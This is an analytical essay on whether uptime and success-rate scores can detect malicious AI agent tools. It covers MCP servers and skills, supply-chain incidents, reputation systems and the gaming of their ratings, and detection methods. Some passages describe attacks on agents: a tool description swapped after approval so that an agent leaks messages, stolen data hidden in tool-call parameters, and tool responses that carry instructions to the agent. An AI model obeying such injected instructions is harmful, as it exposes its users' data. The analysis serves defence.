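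PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions but received only 13 reports. Many downloads were probably automatic, and some users may never have started Python afterwards. Even so, many other machines must have frozen or slowed down, and most of their owners either didn't find the cause or didn't report it. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) gives an early count of 46,996 downloads over 46 minutes, but that period is too short, because the engineer could still download 1.82.8 more than an hour after its release.

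Detection in both cases depended on an unintended side effect and on someone tracing it to its cause. Freund could have attributed the processor use to the failed login attempts, and the FutureSearch engineer could have accepted that Cursor's update was to blame. Both also had data that a public score doesn't include, such as which library was using the processor and which commands the processes were running.

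### Five hundred false alarms for one attack

Claude Code's first guesses were wrong but reasonable, because nearly all frozen laptops and slow servers have innocent causes. Anyone who monitors a large registry faces the same problem. Suppose a registry lists 10,000 tools, 5 of which are compromised in a given week. One in five compromised tools shows an anomaly, such as a jump in latency or errors, but so do 5% of the uncompromised tools, because of updates, busy periods and broken dependencies.

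honest tools with an anomaly = 9,995 × 0.05 ≈ 500

compromised tools with an anomaly = 5 × 0.2 = 1

share of alarms that are true = 1/501 ≈ 0.2%

The anomaly raises the probability that the tool is compromised fourfold, from 0.05% to 0.2%, so it is evidence of compromise. But at an hour per alarm, one person would need about twelve working weeks to check a single week's alarms, and four of the five compromised tools wouldn't have triggered one.

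The assumed rate of 5 in 10,000 is roughly realistic for at least one kind of download. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, scanned 145,000 machine-learning models uploaded to three public platforms and found 41 malicious ones, or about 3 in 10,000. The true number may be higher, because their method detects only models that do something harmful while being observed.

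A second signal, such as the release of a new version, can raise the share of true alarms, provided it is rare among honest tools with an anomaly. Suppose all five compromised tools received their malicious code in a new version that week, and 10% of honest tools also released one. If releases were unrelated to anomalies, requiring both signals would cut the false alarms from 500 to 50. But new versions often cause slowdowns and errors. If half of the anomalies in honest tools followed a release, 250 false alarms would remain.

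It is stronger evidence of an attack if the tool starts sending data to a new host. In Kraishan's census, only 4.2% of servers with several published versions had ever moved to a different host, so such changes should be rare in any one week. Suppose that 0.2% of uncompromised tools start contacting a new host that week, whether or not they show an anomaly, and that 80% of compromised tools do.

| What triggers an alarm | Honest tools flagged | Compromised tools flagged (of 5) | Share of alarms that are true |
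|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | 500 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Anomaly and new version, unrelated | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| Anomaly and new version, often related | 250 | 1 | 0.4% |
| New destination | 20 | 4 | 17% |
| Anomaly and new destination | 1 | 0.8 | 44% |

The last row has the highest share of true alarms, but requiring an anomaly as well as a new destination reduces the expected number of compromised tools found from 4 to 0.8. It would be better to investigate every new destination and use the anomaly only to decide which to look at first. These figures depend on invented rates. An attacker who sends stolen data through a service the tool already uses would also avoid the destination check.

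The LiteLLM and xz attacks both left signs other than a change in reliability. The compromised LiteLLM package sent stolen data to a web address outside the project's infrastructure, and version 1.82.8 had no matching release on GitHub. In xz, the released package contained a line missing from the public source code. Anyone who compared the two could have found the mismatch without first noticing slow logins.

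An agent's software may not supply these signals by itself. *ChainWatch* (2026) notes that an MCP server can change its tool definitions after the user has approved them, and the client has no built-in way to detect this. The protocol doesn't require a log of tool calls either. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, adds that clients don't keep a fingerprint of the approved definitions to compare with later ones. Users who want to be alerted when a tool changes therefore need additional software to record what they approved.

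### Which runtime signals do the work?

Researchers have built detectors that run a suspicious package and monitor what it does. They rely mostly on system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. A user who looks only at the tool's answers doesn't see these calls.

In *DySec*, Mehedi, Islam and colleagues (2025) installed 7,127 malicious and 7,144 benign Python packages on small isolated computers and recorded two minutes of activity for each. They then trained classifiers to tell the malicious packages from the benign ones. Because there were nearly equal numbers of each, guessing would be right about half the time.

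| What the classifier used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sequences of system calls | 94.6% |
| Directories opened | 93.6% |
| Files read and written | 92.0% |
| System calls by type | 88.5% |
| Network connections | 83.7% |
| Dependencies installed | 69.5% |
| All of these | 96.0% |

The file figures are the closest to performance data, since Mehedi and colleagues treat them as a measure of resource use. Similar figures could come from a monitor on the user's machine, but not from a remote probe or a log of successful calls.

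The same study allows a rare direct comparison of success rates, though only for installation, not later use. Of the malicious packages, 86.8% installed successfully, compared with 88.9% of the benign ones. A successful installation would therefore lower a 1% probability of malice to 0.98%, and a failed one would raise it to 1.2%. This is close to the result for the trojanised tool discussed under Bayes' rule, where success did not change the probability. The gap could be larger in other collections, because the researchers matched benign packages to malicious ones by name and description and ran them all on one type of computer.

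Severe failures were stronger evidence of an attack. Twenty-seven malicious packages and no benign ones made the computer freeze, shut down, wait endlessly or get stuck in a loop of versions. By the rule of three, the rate among benign packages is probably below 0.042%, so these symptoms are probably at least nine times as common among malicious packages. A freeze like the one LiteLLM caused is therefore worth investigating, but only 0.4% of the malicious packages caused any of these symptoms.

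Even detailed behavioural data doesn't remove the base-rate problem. The full classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of benign packages and missed about 5% of malicious ones. In the registry of 10,000 tools, it would flag nearly all 5 compromised tools along with some 320 benign ones, so only about 1.5% of the flagged tools would be compromised. Some benign packages do what the classifier is meant to detect. It flagged PySocks, for example, because the package handles proxy connections, which is its advertised purpose.

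*Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) also notes that malicious Python packages may perform the same network and file operations as legitimate ones, but for a different purpose. Ali and Case describe an earlier system that looked for suspicious system calls while a machine-learning model loaded. Of the models it flagged, 84% were false positives. Their own detector links each system call to the step of loading or running the model that caused it, which separates the model's actions from the ordinary activity of the surrounding software. It then compares the resulting sequences with 195 attack patterns. It had no false positives on an independent test set, but it misses harmful code that doesn't run during the test.

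*The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant test for skills. A language model judged 80 malicious and 60 benign skills. The paper scores the results with F1, which combines the share of malicious skills found and the share of alarms that are correct, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. F1 was 0.70 when the model received only the skills' contents. It rose to 0.85 when the model also received a record of what happened as an agent tried each skill in a sandbox. Adding results from a code scan raised it to 0.89, with 68 of the 80 malicious skills found and 5 false alarms.

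The sandbox recorded the agent's actions, processes, network traffic and file changes. Truong-Le and colleagues did not treat a failure to run as a sign of malice, because a missing dependency can break any skill. They also caution that a single run can't cover everything a skill might do, so a skill that does no harm in the sandbox could still be malicious.

None of these detectors relies mainly on a tool's response time or success rate. The researchers haven't ruled out response time through testing, so it might improve detection. But the gains they report come from data on what a program did to the machine.

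### What a level and a change can each support

A tool's usual level of reliability is useful for planning. A tool with 99.9% uptime is likely to be unavailable for about 43 minutes in 30 days, which may help someone choose between two otherwise similar tools. The usual level is also a baseline for detecting changes. An extra half second of latency stands out if a tool normally stays within 10 milliseconds of 300, but means little if its latency swings between 100 and 900 milliseconds on ordinary days. Suppose that only 0.5% of benign tools with such steady records show an anomaly in a week, instead of 5%. In a registry of 10,000 such tools, false alarms would fall from 500 to 50, and the share of alarms that are true would rise from 0.2% to 2%.

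A change in reliability can justify investigating a tool, especially if it coincides with a new version or destination. It isn't enough to call the tool malicious, because at the rates assumed here, nearly all tools with an anomaly are benign.

The absence of a change is much weaker evidence. In the example, 80% of compromised tools and 95% of honest ones show no anomaly, so a week without an anomaly lowers the probability of compromise only from 0.05% to 0.042%. Further weeks without one add little if the malicious code runs smoothly, since the same tool will probably continue to show none. An attacker may also introduce changes gradually, so that the monitor treats each small shift as normal. *TrustShiftProbe* leaves such attackers to future work, so its results don't show how well a monitor would detect them.

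## What happens when reliability scores decide which tools are used?

A tool's owner has little reason to tamper with a reliability score that nobody uses. Once agents or directories start choosing tools by score, a high score brings in users, and attackers want users as much as honest developers do. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, expected online reputation in general to attract more attacks as its value grew.

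A registry might hold 20 currency-conversion tools, one of them trojanised. If agents pick at random, the trojanised tool gets 5% of the calls. If every agent picks the tool with the highest reliability score and the attacker reaches first place, it gets all of them. The share of malicious tools is 5% in both cases, so when scores decide selection, users' risk depends less on that share than on how easily an attacker can reach first place.

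Choosing tools by score also affects the economic argument for trusting established tools. Under that argument, a selfish owner stays honest as long as the expected loss from being caught, q × V, exceeds the gain from an attack, G, where q is the chance of being caught and V is the future profit the owner would lose. If a high score brings ten times as many users to a tool that charges per call, V and G both grow about tenfold, so the two effects roughly cancel out. If the tool is free, V stays near zero and only G grows.

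All of this depends on how many agents really choose by score, as the tool description on Drio's page tells them to.

### What pooled records do well

An agent about to use a tool for the first time knows nothing about it, but thousands of other agents may already have used it. Sharing records works in other markets. *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* (Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, 2009) cites research finding that reputation systems on sites such as eBay help buyers avoid fraud and let reputable sellers charge more.

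*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) proposes reputation scores for agents, based on latency, error rates and safety violations. The scores would help a community avoid clumsy or malicious agents that pass checks on their code but fail in use. Any client can record latency and errors automatically, but a safety violation can lower a score only if somebody notices it.

A more detailed design comes from Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, who built a platform called Cairn. An agent looks up a tool before using it and afterwards submits a rating s between 0 (harmful) and 1 (flawless). Cairn keeps two totals for each tool, α for good evidence and β for bad, which both start at 1. A full-weight rating adds s to α and 1 − s to β. Whatever either total has gained above 1 halves every three days. The score is then

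μ = α / (α + β)

n = α + β − 2

c = n / (n + 3)

score = c × μ + (1 − c) × 0.5

Here n is the amount of evidence that has not yet faded, and c is the confidence. An unrated tool has a score of 0.5 and a confidence of 0, so users can tell it apart from a tool with many mediocre ratings. A single rating of 0 only lowers a new tool's score to 0.458.

The fading makes the score drop faster when a good tool starts failing. Suppose a tool gets ten perfect ratings a day for 100 days, and then starts giving everyone wrong answers, which they rate 0. Three days later, its lifetime average is still 97% and its 30-day average is 90%, but its Cairn score has dropped from about 0.95 to 0.50.

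### What the simulation tested

Chard and colleagues tested the scoring method in a simulation where agents call each other and then rate the result. They gave the agents six kinds of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Answers | Ratings of others |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Always correct | Truthful |
| Faulty | Correct with a set probability | Truthful |
| Persistent liar | Always wrong | Truthful |
| Slanderer | Always wrong | 0 for everyone |
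| Colluder | Correct only for its own group | 1 for its group, 0 for others |
| Camouflaged | Correct at first, then always wrong | Truthful |

For faulty agents, the final score differed from the true share of correct answers by only 0.017 on average. The method also identified persistent liars with an F1 of 1.00 when agents chose whom to call at random, and 0.94 when they favoured high scorers. These liars gave wrong answers but rated others truthfully, so the F1 values don't measure how well the method identifies dishonest raters.

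When agents called only agents above a fixed threshold for score and confidence, F1 fell to 0.07, because low scorers got no more calls and therefore no more ratings. The low F1 overstates the harm, because it measures whether the system labels liars correctly, and a liar that nobody calls can't mislead anyone. The greater harm is probably to honest agents that start badly and never get the calls they need to recover. Hoffman and colleagues describe a similar problem in networks where a temporary connection fault gives an honest participant a low reputation.

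False ratings did little damage while dishonest agents were a minority. As slanderers approached half of the population, the system began to flag nearly all the honest agents, and it stopped detecting colluders once they were no longer a minority. It detected 95% of the camouflaged agents within the simulated period.

Every dishonest agent in the simulation gives wrong answers, false ratings or both, and the raters always know whether an answer was right. None of the six behaviours includes harm during a successful call, so a trojanised tool that returns correct exchange rates while copying access keys would look the same as an honest agent. With ten ratings a day, it would keep its Cairn score of about 0.95 as long as nobody noticed the theft.

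Cairn's real ratings can contain some security evidence. In one integration, a small language model reads each tool call and part of the response, and gives a rating of 0 if the response contains instructions for the agent. In a separate trial on Moltbook, a social platform for agents, a model rated 14,966 comments and flagged 18 as attempts to instruct an agent. Both checks depend on reading what a tool or agent sends back, which an ordinary success rate doesn't require, and they can't show what a tool does with the user's files.

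Warnings are also harder to find than positive ratings in Cairn, which lets an agent describe a task and search for suitable tools. In tests on 218 real tools and data sources, the right one appeared in the first five results 65% of the time overall, but only 34% of the time for those with mostly negative ratings, compared with 72% for the rest. Chard and colleagues therefore warn against treating a tool's absence from the results as evidence that it is safe.

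### How an attacker gets a good score

The attacks that Hoffman and colleagues survey come mostly from file-sharing networks and online markets, but they apply to agent tools with little change.

A tool's owner can behave well until the tool's score is high and then attack, as the people behind the cloned skills on skills.sh did with install counts. The survey calls such participants traitors. Some systems give recent bad behaviour more weight so that a traitor's score falls faster, but false complaints about an honest tool then also take effect faster. An owner with several tools can also rotate them, attacking with some while the others rebuild their scores.

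After somebody exposes a malicious tool, its author can publish it again under a new name and start with a clean record, which is known as whitewashing. A directory can discourage this by giving newcomers low scores that rise slowly, but honest newcomers then have to wait for good scores too.

An attacker can also harm only a few users. The survey has no separate class for this, and the closest is the mole, a member of a colluding group who deals honestly with outsiders. A tool could succeed on 99.5% of calls but rob one customer in every thousand. Even if those victims reported all their calls as failures, its success rate would fall only to about 99.4%, and it would still rank above an honest competitor with 98%.

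Attackers can use fake accounts, known as Sybil identities, to praise a tool without waiting for real users. They can also use these accounts to slander competitors, which is just as useful when only rank order matters. Requiring proof of a real transaction doesn't fully solve this, because attackers can use the fake accounts to carry out real transactions with the tool.

Finally, an attacker can take the scoring service offline. A gate that depends on the service must then either block every tool or let tools through without a score. Hoffman and colleagues note that this attack may be as attractive as faking scores when an automated system has to decide quickly.

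### What happened in an open registry

ERC-8004, which launched on Ethereum in January 2026, is a standard for registering and rating AI agents on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. A client can rate an agent by posting a number with up to two tags, such as "uptime" and "successRate". Anyone except the agent's owner and authorised operators can post a rating. Nothing checks that a client who posts an uptime figure has measured it.

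Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected all the ratings on three blockchains, Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, up to 13 May 2026. The registry lists agents, some of which offer their services through MCP, so the results apply to tools only by analogy. They set out four conditions that a score must meet to be trustworthy when someone is trying to manipulate it:

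1. Commensurability: the ratings in an average measure the same thing on the same scale.
2. Robustness: a dishonest minority can't move the score wherever it likes.
3. Groundedness: each rating comes from a real interaction that others can verify.
4. Economic soundness: manipulating the score costs more than the attacker can gain from it.

The registry met none of them. Ratings under the same tag used different scales. On Ethereum, for example, some clients gave a "review" out of 5 and others out of 100, so averaging a 4 and an 86 would give a meaningless 45. On Base, 730 entries recorded revenue, mostly in the hundreds or thousands, in the same field that other clients used for ratings.

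The second condition failed because the registry's own summary function calculates a plain mean and accepts almost any number. If an agent has n ratings with a mean of m, a single new entry v moves the mean to any target T, where

v = (n + 1) × T − n × m

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. To bring its mean down to 0, an attacker needs one entry of

v = 1,553 × 0 − 1,552 × 99.9 ≈ −155,000

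If the registry accepted only ratings from 0 to 100, a single rating of 0 would lower this agent's mean from 99.9 to about 99.8. Most agents have far fewer ratings, though. Even with this limit, the median agent on each blockchain would need only one more rating of 100 to reach a mean of 90.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
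| Ratings without proof of payment or a link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of manipulating an agent's score | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

A rating without proof of payment may still be genuine, since the reviewer may have used a free service or not bothered to attach the proof. Xiong and colleagues therefore checked whether the reviewers on Base had ever made the type of payment that clients commonly use to pay agents there, and found that only 6.2% had.

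The Sybil figures are estimates. The researchers flagged reviewers whose accounts got their first funds from the same source, directly or through a chain of other accounts. A company that sets up accounts for many independent customers could produce the same pattern, so some flagged reviewers may be genuine.

Some of the behaviour is hard to explain innocently. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of those accounts made no further transactions. At the median price on Base, the 800 ratings would have cost about $2.

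Among agents that had both flagged and other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BSC.

Faking a rating costs little even compared with the small sums these agents earn. Among agents on Base with traceable payments, the median agent had received about $0.70, 259 times the cost of a fake rating.

The study doesn't show that anyone lost money because of a manipulated score. The standard also warns against averaging everyone's ratings, and other services are expected to choose trustworthy reviewers and calculate better scores. But Xiong and colleagues found that the system for assessing reviewers did not yet exist. The market is also immature. Only 3% to 15% of registered agents, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file that listed a service. The Sybil shares could be quite different in a busier market,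 or on a directory that takes its own measurements.

### How a score can penalise protection

Even without false ratings, choosing by success rate could favour less secure tools. A well-protected server deliberately rejects callers who haven't logged in, requests beyond a caller's limit and malformed input. If a monitor counts these refusals as failures, protection lowers the score. This argument is based on how success rates work, and its practical importance depends on how each monitor counts refusals.

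Suppose two equally dependable servers receive the same 1,000 calls. One is open and answers everyone, and we'll assume that its answers to malformed requests still have a valid form.

| Outcome | Open server | Protected server |
|---|---|---|
| Valid response | 980 | 900 |
| Server fault | 20 | 20 |
| Refused: no valid login | 0 | 30 |
| Refused: too many requests | 0 | 20 |
| Refused: malformed input | 0 | 30 |
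| Success rate if refusals count as failures | 98.0% | 90.0% |
| Success rate if refusals are left out | 98.0% | 97.8% |

A directory that requires a 95% success rate would reject the protected server under the first counting method and accept it under the second. Under Dominion Observatory's definition, the result depends on whether a polite refusal counts as a valid response.

Uptime can have the same problem, because a monitor without a login may record a server as missing when the server denies it access, as Padilla's scans would have done.

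If a better score brings more users, developers have a reason to remove whatever lowers it. They could drop login requirements, raise request limits or accept input they should reject. Network access without authentication was already the most common weakness in Kraishan's census, and developers would have one more reason to leave it unfixed if requiring a login lowered their score.

Leaving refusals out of the calculation would let an overloaded server hide its own faults by reporting them as "too many requests", and would give the open server in the table a perfect success rate. It would be better to publish the refusal rate separately and give the monitor its own login. The monitor could also send a few calls without a login and, if the tool is meant to require one, count a refusal as the correct response.

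### Which repairs address hidden harm?

Xiong and colleagues recommend several changes to ERC-8004 but have not yet implemented or tested them. A fixed scale for each tag would make ratings comparable. The other changes are meant to make false ratings harder or more expensive.

One defense against fake ratings is to accept only those tied to a verified payment or task. This would exclude reviewers who have never used the agent, but it wouldn't stop attackers from buying their own service. An attacker who pays their own tool ten cents for a call gets the ten cents back and loses only the transaction fees. Hoffman and colleagues likewise judge proof of transactions useful against individual cheats but weak against groups.

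Another option is to replace the mean with a median or a trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme ratings. A single entry of −155,000 would then have almost no effect. However, an attacker who can create accounts freely can still outnumber the honest reviewers. If an agent has four ratings of 70, five fake ratings of 100 would raise its median to 100 and cost less than two cents on Base. At the same price, controlling the median of the agent with 1,552 ratings would cost about $4.

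A median therefore needs to be combined with limits on Sybil identities. Xiong and colleagues suggest limiting the influence of each reviewer and of each group of accounts funded from the same source. They also suggest making influence more expensive, for example by requiring reviewers to put down a deposit that they lose if someone successfully disputes their rating. Attackers can get around the group limit by funding their accounts separately, but this takes more work than attacking the current system does.

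A directory that probes tools itself doesn't have to rely on ratings that may be false. Wibowo and Polyzos describe a version in which a client gives an unfamiliar agent test tasks to see whether it can do what it advertises. This could expose wrong answers as well as downtime. But a tool that detects the probe can behave better for it than for its users.

None of these repairs addresses harm that users can't see. Suppose 1,000 real customers pay for a trojanised tool, receive correct answers and give it honest ratings of 100. Every rating has proof of payment, no reviewer is a Sybil, and the mean and the median are both 100. The score accurately reflects what the customers experienced, even though the tool may have stolen all of their access keys.

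A deposit from the tool's owner, rather than its reviewers, could deter hidden harm. If the owner loses a deposit D when caught, the condition for staying honest becomes

q × (V + D) > G

Suppose a tool's owner would lose $12,000 of future profit if caught, and an attack is worth $12,000. If the chance of being caught is 10%, the deposit has to exceed $108,000 to deter the attack, which few honest developers could afford. If the chance is 80%, anything above $3,000 is enough. The size of the deposit therefore depends mainly on how likely someone is to discover the harm, and more ratings from satisfied customers don't raise that chance.

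## How should reliability and security evidence be used together?

Directories that hold both reliability and security evidence about a tool often combine them in a weighted average. An average is easy to publish, but it lets good results on some dimensions offset a terrible result on another.

### What a weighted average hides

One such score comes from NULL, in *null-trust-score*, an MCP server that agents can query to check whether another server is safe to connect to. Security makes up 25% of the total, reliability 20%, maintenance 20%, documentation 15%, design 10% and popularity 10%. "Reliability" here covers error handling and timeouts, not measured uptime. A tool with no security and full marks for everything else gets

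0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 100 = 75

which earns a B, the grade for totals from 60 to 79. With a security mark of only 20 out of 100, the same tool would reach 80 and get an A. A tool with perfect security and nothing else would get 25, a D, and would appear in the list of badly graded servers that agents can request.

The alternative is to require a minimum on each dimension. Suppose a tool needs at least 60 for security, 60 for reliability and 30 for each of the others. The two methods then disagree about all three of these hypothetical tools:

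| Tool | Security | Reliability | Each of the other four | Weighted total | Minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished but insecure | 0 | 100 | 100 | 75 (B) | Fails |
| Plain but sound | 90 | 70 | 40 | 58.5 (C) | Passes |
| Secure but often failing | 95 | 30 | 90 | 79.25 (B) | Fails |

Giving security more weight reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If security counted for half the total, a tool with full marks elsewhere would still need a security score of only 20 out of 100 to get a B.

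A minimum rule can pass an unsafe tool, because the security score is itself an average. NULL's scheme averages input validation, credential handling and sandboxing, so a tool with one fatal flaw can still score 70. A directory should therefore also reject any tool with an unresolved critical finding, whatever its scores. A minimum rule also needs data that directories often lack. NULL had fully reviewed the code of only 3 of its 53 servers and scored the other 50 automatically from maintenance and popularity. If a missing security review counts as a fail, at most three servers can pass. It would be more useful to label the other 50 as unreviewed and let people try them without access to anything valuable.

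### Do people need a single number?

Rhumb argues in *Static MCP Scores Are a Baseline. Runtime Trust Is the Missing Overlay* that a score at least gives people a first filter for choosing tools. Without one, it says, they fall back on GitHub stars and launch-day excitement, which are worse guides. Rhumb sells services for running agent tools, so it has an interest in the answer, but the point is reasonable because a detailed security report doesn't help people who won't read it.

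Evidence on how people approve tool calls supports this. In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven applications that connect to MCP servers. Some showed the user every parameter of a call before it ran, but the user had to scroll sideways to see the full values. Huang and colleagues placed stolen data just outside the visible part, assuming that people who approve many calls stop checking. Five of the seven applications did not check tool descriptions for malicious content.

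Rhumb replies that a single number puts very different risks on the same scale. A tool that only reads local files and a tool that can write to a customer database may both "work", but misjudging the second does far more harm. Rhumb would show a baseline assessment of the tool's design next to recent data on whether callers can reach it, log in and complete their work. In a later post, *MCP Server Quality Signals for Agents* (2026), Rhumb replaces the ranking with a choice between promoting the tool, quarantining it and using no tool.

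The need for a short result is a good reason to avoid long reports, but not to prefer an average over a minimum rule, because an agent can act on a word like "quarantine" as easily as on a number. The directory can still use reliability to rank the tools that pass.

### How established standards treat the two

Auditors and software engineers have long assessed reliability and security under separate headings. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the criteria for SOC 2 reports, in which an independent accountant examines a service company's controls. AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) treats these as five categories. An accountant can report on any of them alone or in combination, so a customer has to check which categories a report covers. Security means protection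 against unauthorised access, unauthorised disclosure and damage. Availability means that people can use the system when the company's objectives require it. The definition sets no minimum level of performance, so a SOC 2 report on availability does not guarantee 99.9% uptime.

Common criteria, on matters such as access and change management, apply to all five categories. A report on security needs only these criteria, while a report on availability needs some additional ones too. An accountant who assesses availability therefore has to consider many of the same controls as one who assesses security, but a tool can have a record of high uptime without anyone examining those controls.

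These criteria are still current. AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria (With Revised Points of Focus – 2022)* (2023) updates the explanatory notes, and Colby's *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* (2023) confirms that the criteria did not change. According to Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2*, the AICPA's 2026 proposals concern how accountants carry out examinations and add no new criteria.

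ISO/IEC 25010 is an international standard that sets out qualities for specifying and evaluating software. The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), lists nine. arc42's *Q42 for ISO users* puts reliability and security on separate branches, with availability under reliability, and confidentiality and integrity under security. The ISO 25000 website's page *Reliability* defines faultlessness, one part of reliability, as performing without fault "under normal operation", which is also what a success rate mostly measures. arc42's *ISO/IEC 25010* describes security in terms of whether people and other products have only the access to data that they are authorised to have.

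One standard gives availability its own category and the other puts it under reliability, while the definition used earlier for tools includes it in security. Neither standard treats availability as a substitute for confidentiality. Because the standards list these qualities separately, an assessor has to examine each one, though the separate headings don't prove that the qualities are statistically unrelated.

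### Which evidence answers which question?

In November 2025 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, published *A Practical Guide for Securely Using Third-Party MCP Servers*, which covers sandboxing, finding servers safely, approval procedures, minimal access and human oversight. SC Media's *MCP servers emerge as new supply chain risk as real attacks accelerate* summarises the guide as three principles: know what a server can access, restrict and check its behaviour, and keep monitoring it while it runs. How far anyone can follow this advice depends heavily on where the tool runs.

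| Evidence or control | Package on the user's machine | Remote server |
|---|---|---|
| Code scan | Can cover the files that will run | Covers published code, which the operator may not be running |
| Pinned version | Holds until the user updates | The operator can change the code at any time |
| Version comparison | Shows every changed line | Shows only changes in tool descriptions and addresses |
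| Restricted permissions | Limit files, network and access tokens | Limit only access tokens and the data sent |
| Network log | Shows where the tool connects | Shows only the connection to the server |

Code scanning looks for known kinds of flaw. Red Hat's *Model Context Protocol MCP understanding security risks and controls* recommends scanning both the tool's own code and the packages it depends on. Both scans need repeating because researchers may later find flaws in old code. The US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), advises organisations to choose projects that are still maintained and to apply their strictest code audit to MCP servers. Careful reading of the code can uncover many problems, and NULL's three full reviews produced 46 findings. But the earlier tests showed that scanners miss many malicious tools and flag many harmless ones, so a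 clean scan is a reason for more confidence in a tool but not proof that it is safe.

Provenance is evidence of where a tool came from. The publisher computes a hash, a short value that changes if the file changes, and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the file is the one the publisher signed. A fuller record also lists the source code and build system that produced the file. Such a record could have exposed codexui-android, whose harmful code was in the npm package but not in the public source.

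A dishonest developer can still produce a valid signature. The developer of postmark-mcp could have put a genuine signature on the version that copied users' email, and users would have had to notice that the signature wasn't Postmark's. Red Hat adds that an attacker who can change the source code can compromise users despite signing, since the publisher may then build and sign the altered version.

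Pinning means installing one exact version, ideally with its hash, and refusing any other until somebody approves it. Pinning postmark-mcp at 1.0.15 would have blocked the harmful line in 1.0.16. But a company that pinned mcp-remote at 0.1.15 would have kept a critical vulnerability after 0.1.16 fixed it. Pinning therefore works only if somebody reviews new versions promptly and has a faster procedure for security fixes.

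Comparing the new version with the old one makes that review manageable. The change in postmark-mcp was one line, and the tampered Claude Code extension differed from the genuine one by 66 lines. A reviewer can look for new network destinations, new reads of password files, new dependencies and requests for wider permissions. The method is much weaker for an update that rewrites half the code, a tool that downloads more code when it starts, or a tool like ClawdBot Agent, which was harmful from its first version.

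Tool descriptions need the same treatment. The client can store a hash of each approved description and compare it with the current description's hash at every connection. Checking once per connection is not enough because, as Corgea's *MCP security best practices* points out, the client can fetch the tool list again while running. The NSA describes a demonstration in which a malicious server showed a harmless description at installation and switched to a harmful one after its second use. The new description made the agent's software take messages from a separate, trusted WhatsApp server and expose them. The WhatsApp server worked normally throughout, so its success rate would not have revealed the attack. Users need to assess the combination of tools they connect as well as each tool alone.

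### Limiting what a tool can do

Permission limits can reduce the damage from a malicious tool that every other check has missed. *Security Best Practices*, draft guidance from the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project, recommends that client software run local servers in a sandbox with minimal privileges and restricted access to files and the network. The user then grants more access, such as to one folder, when a task needs it. For access tokens, it also recommends starting with permission for low-risk reading and asking for wider permission only when the agent first attempts something that requires it.

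In an example from NSA, users of the GitHub MCP server gave it blanket permission to act for them, so a malicious or compromised tool could read private code and publish it in a public project. A token limited to one project would have protected their other projects.

Permissions can't prevent every misuse of the access a tool needs for its job. An email tool has to send email, and postmark-mcp did its damage by sending extra copies of real messages. A network rule that allowed connections only to the email provider would not have stopped it, because the copies went out through that same provider.

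The NSA found that many MCP systems keep no logs or record only minimal operational data, and it recommends keeping a traceable record of what happened in each session. For an email tool, a useful log includes a comparison of the recipients the agent requested with those the message was actually sent to. If the agent named one recipient and the email provider's log shows two, something is wrong.

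### Choosing an email tool

Suppose a small company wants an agent to email order confirmations to customers. The emails can wait until the next day. The company has found three tools and has uptime figures for each.

| | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uptime | 99.99% | 99.5% | 98% |
| Downtime in 30 days | 4 minutes | 3.6 hours | 14.4 hours |
| Provenance | Remote server, unknown operator, no public code | Remote server run by the company's email provider | Signed open-source package, pinned, on the company's own server |
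| Permissions | Read, send and delete in the whole mailbox | Send only, from one address | Send only, from one address |

If the past is a fair guide, the uptime figures show how much service the company can expect to lose, but not how the lost time is spread. Tool C's 14.4 hours of downtime could be a single outage or 864 one-minute outages. Either would be tolerable because the confirmations can wait a day, as long as the agent keeps unsent messages and tries again.

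The permissions determine how much harm a tool could do if it turned out to be malicious. Tool A's operator could read every message in the mailbox, including links for resetting the company's other passwords. Tools B and C could send false messages to customers or misuse the addresses and orders they receive, but they could not read old email. This rules out Tool A, whose permissions go far beyond what the job requires. Its downtime of only four minutes doesn't make up for this, because the company has little use for the extra uptime.

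If Tool A's operator accepted a send-only token, the worst outcome would be less serious, but a stranger would still receive every customer's address and order. Tool B's operator already handles the company's email, so using its server gives the data to nobody new. That advantage depends on the server belonging to the provider, so the company should get the server's address from the provider's website, not from a registry search.

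Provenance doesn't show whether Tool B has exploitable flaws, and the company can't scan code that runs on somebody else's machine. It could ask the provider for a SOC 2 report that covers security and includes this server. A type 2 report would be better because the accountant tests whether the controls worked over a period, while a type 1 report covers only their design. With Tool C, the company can scan the code and compare every update, but it has to do that work and install the security fixes itself.

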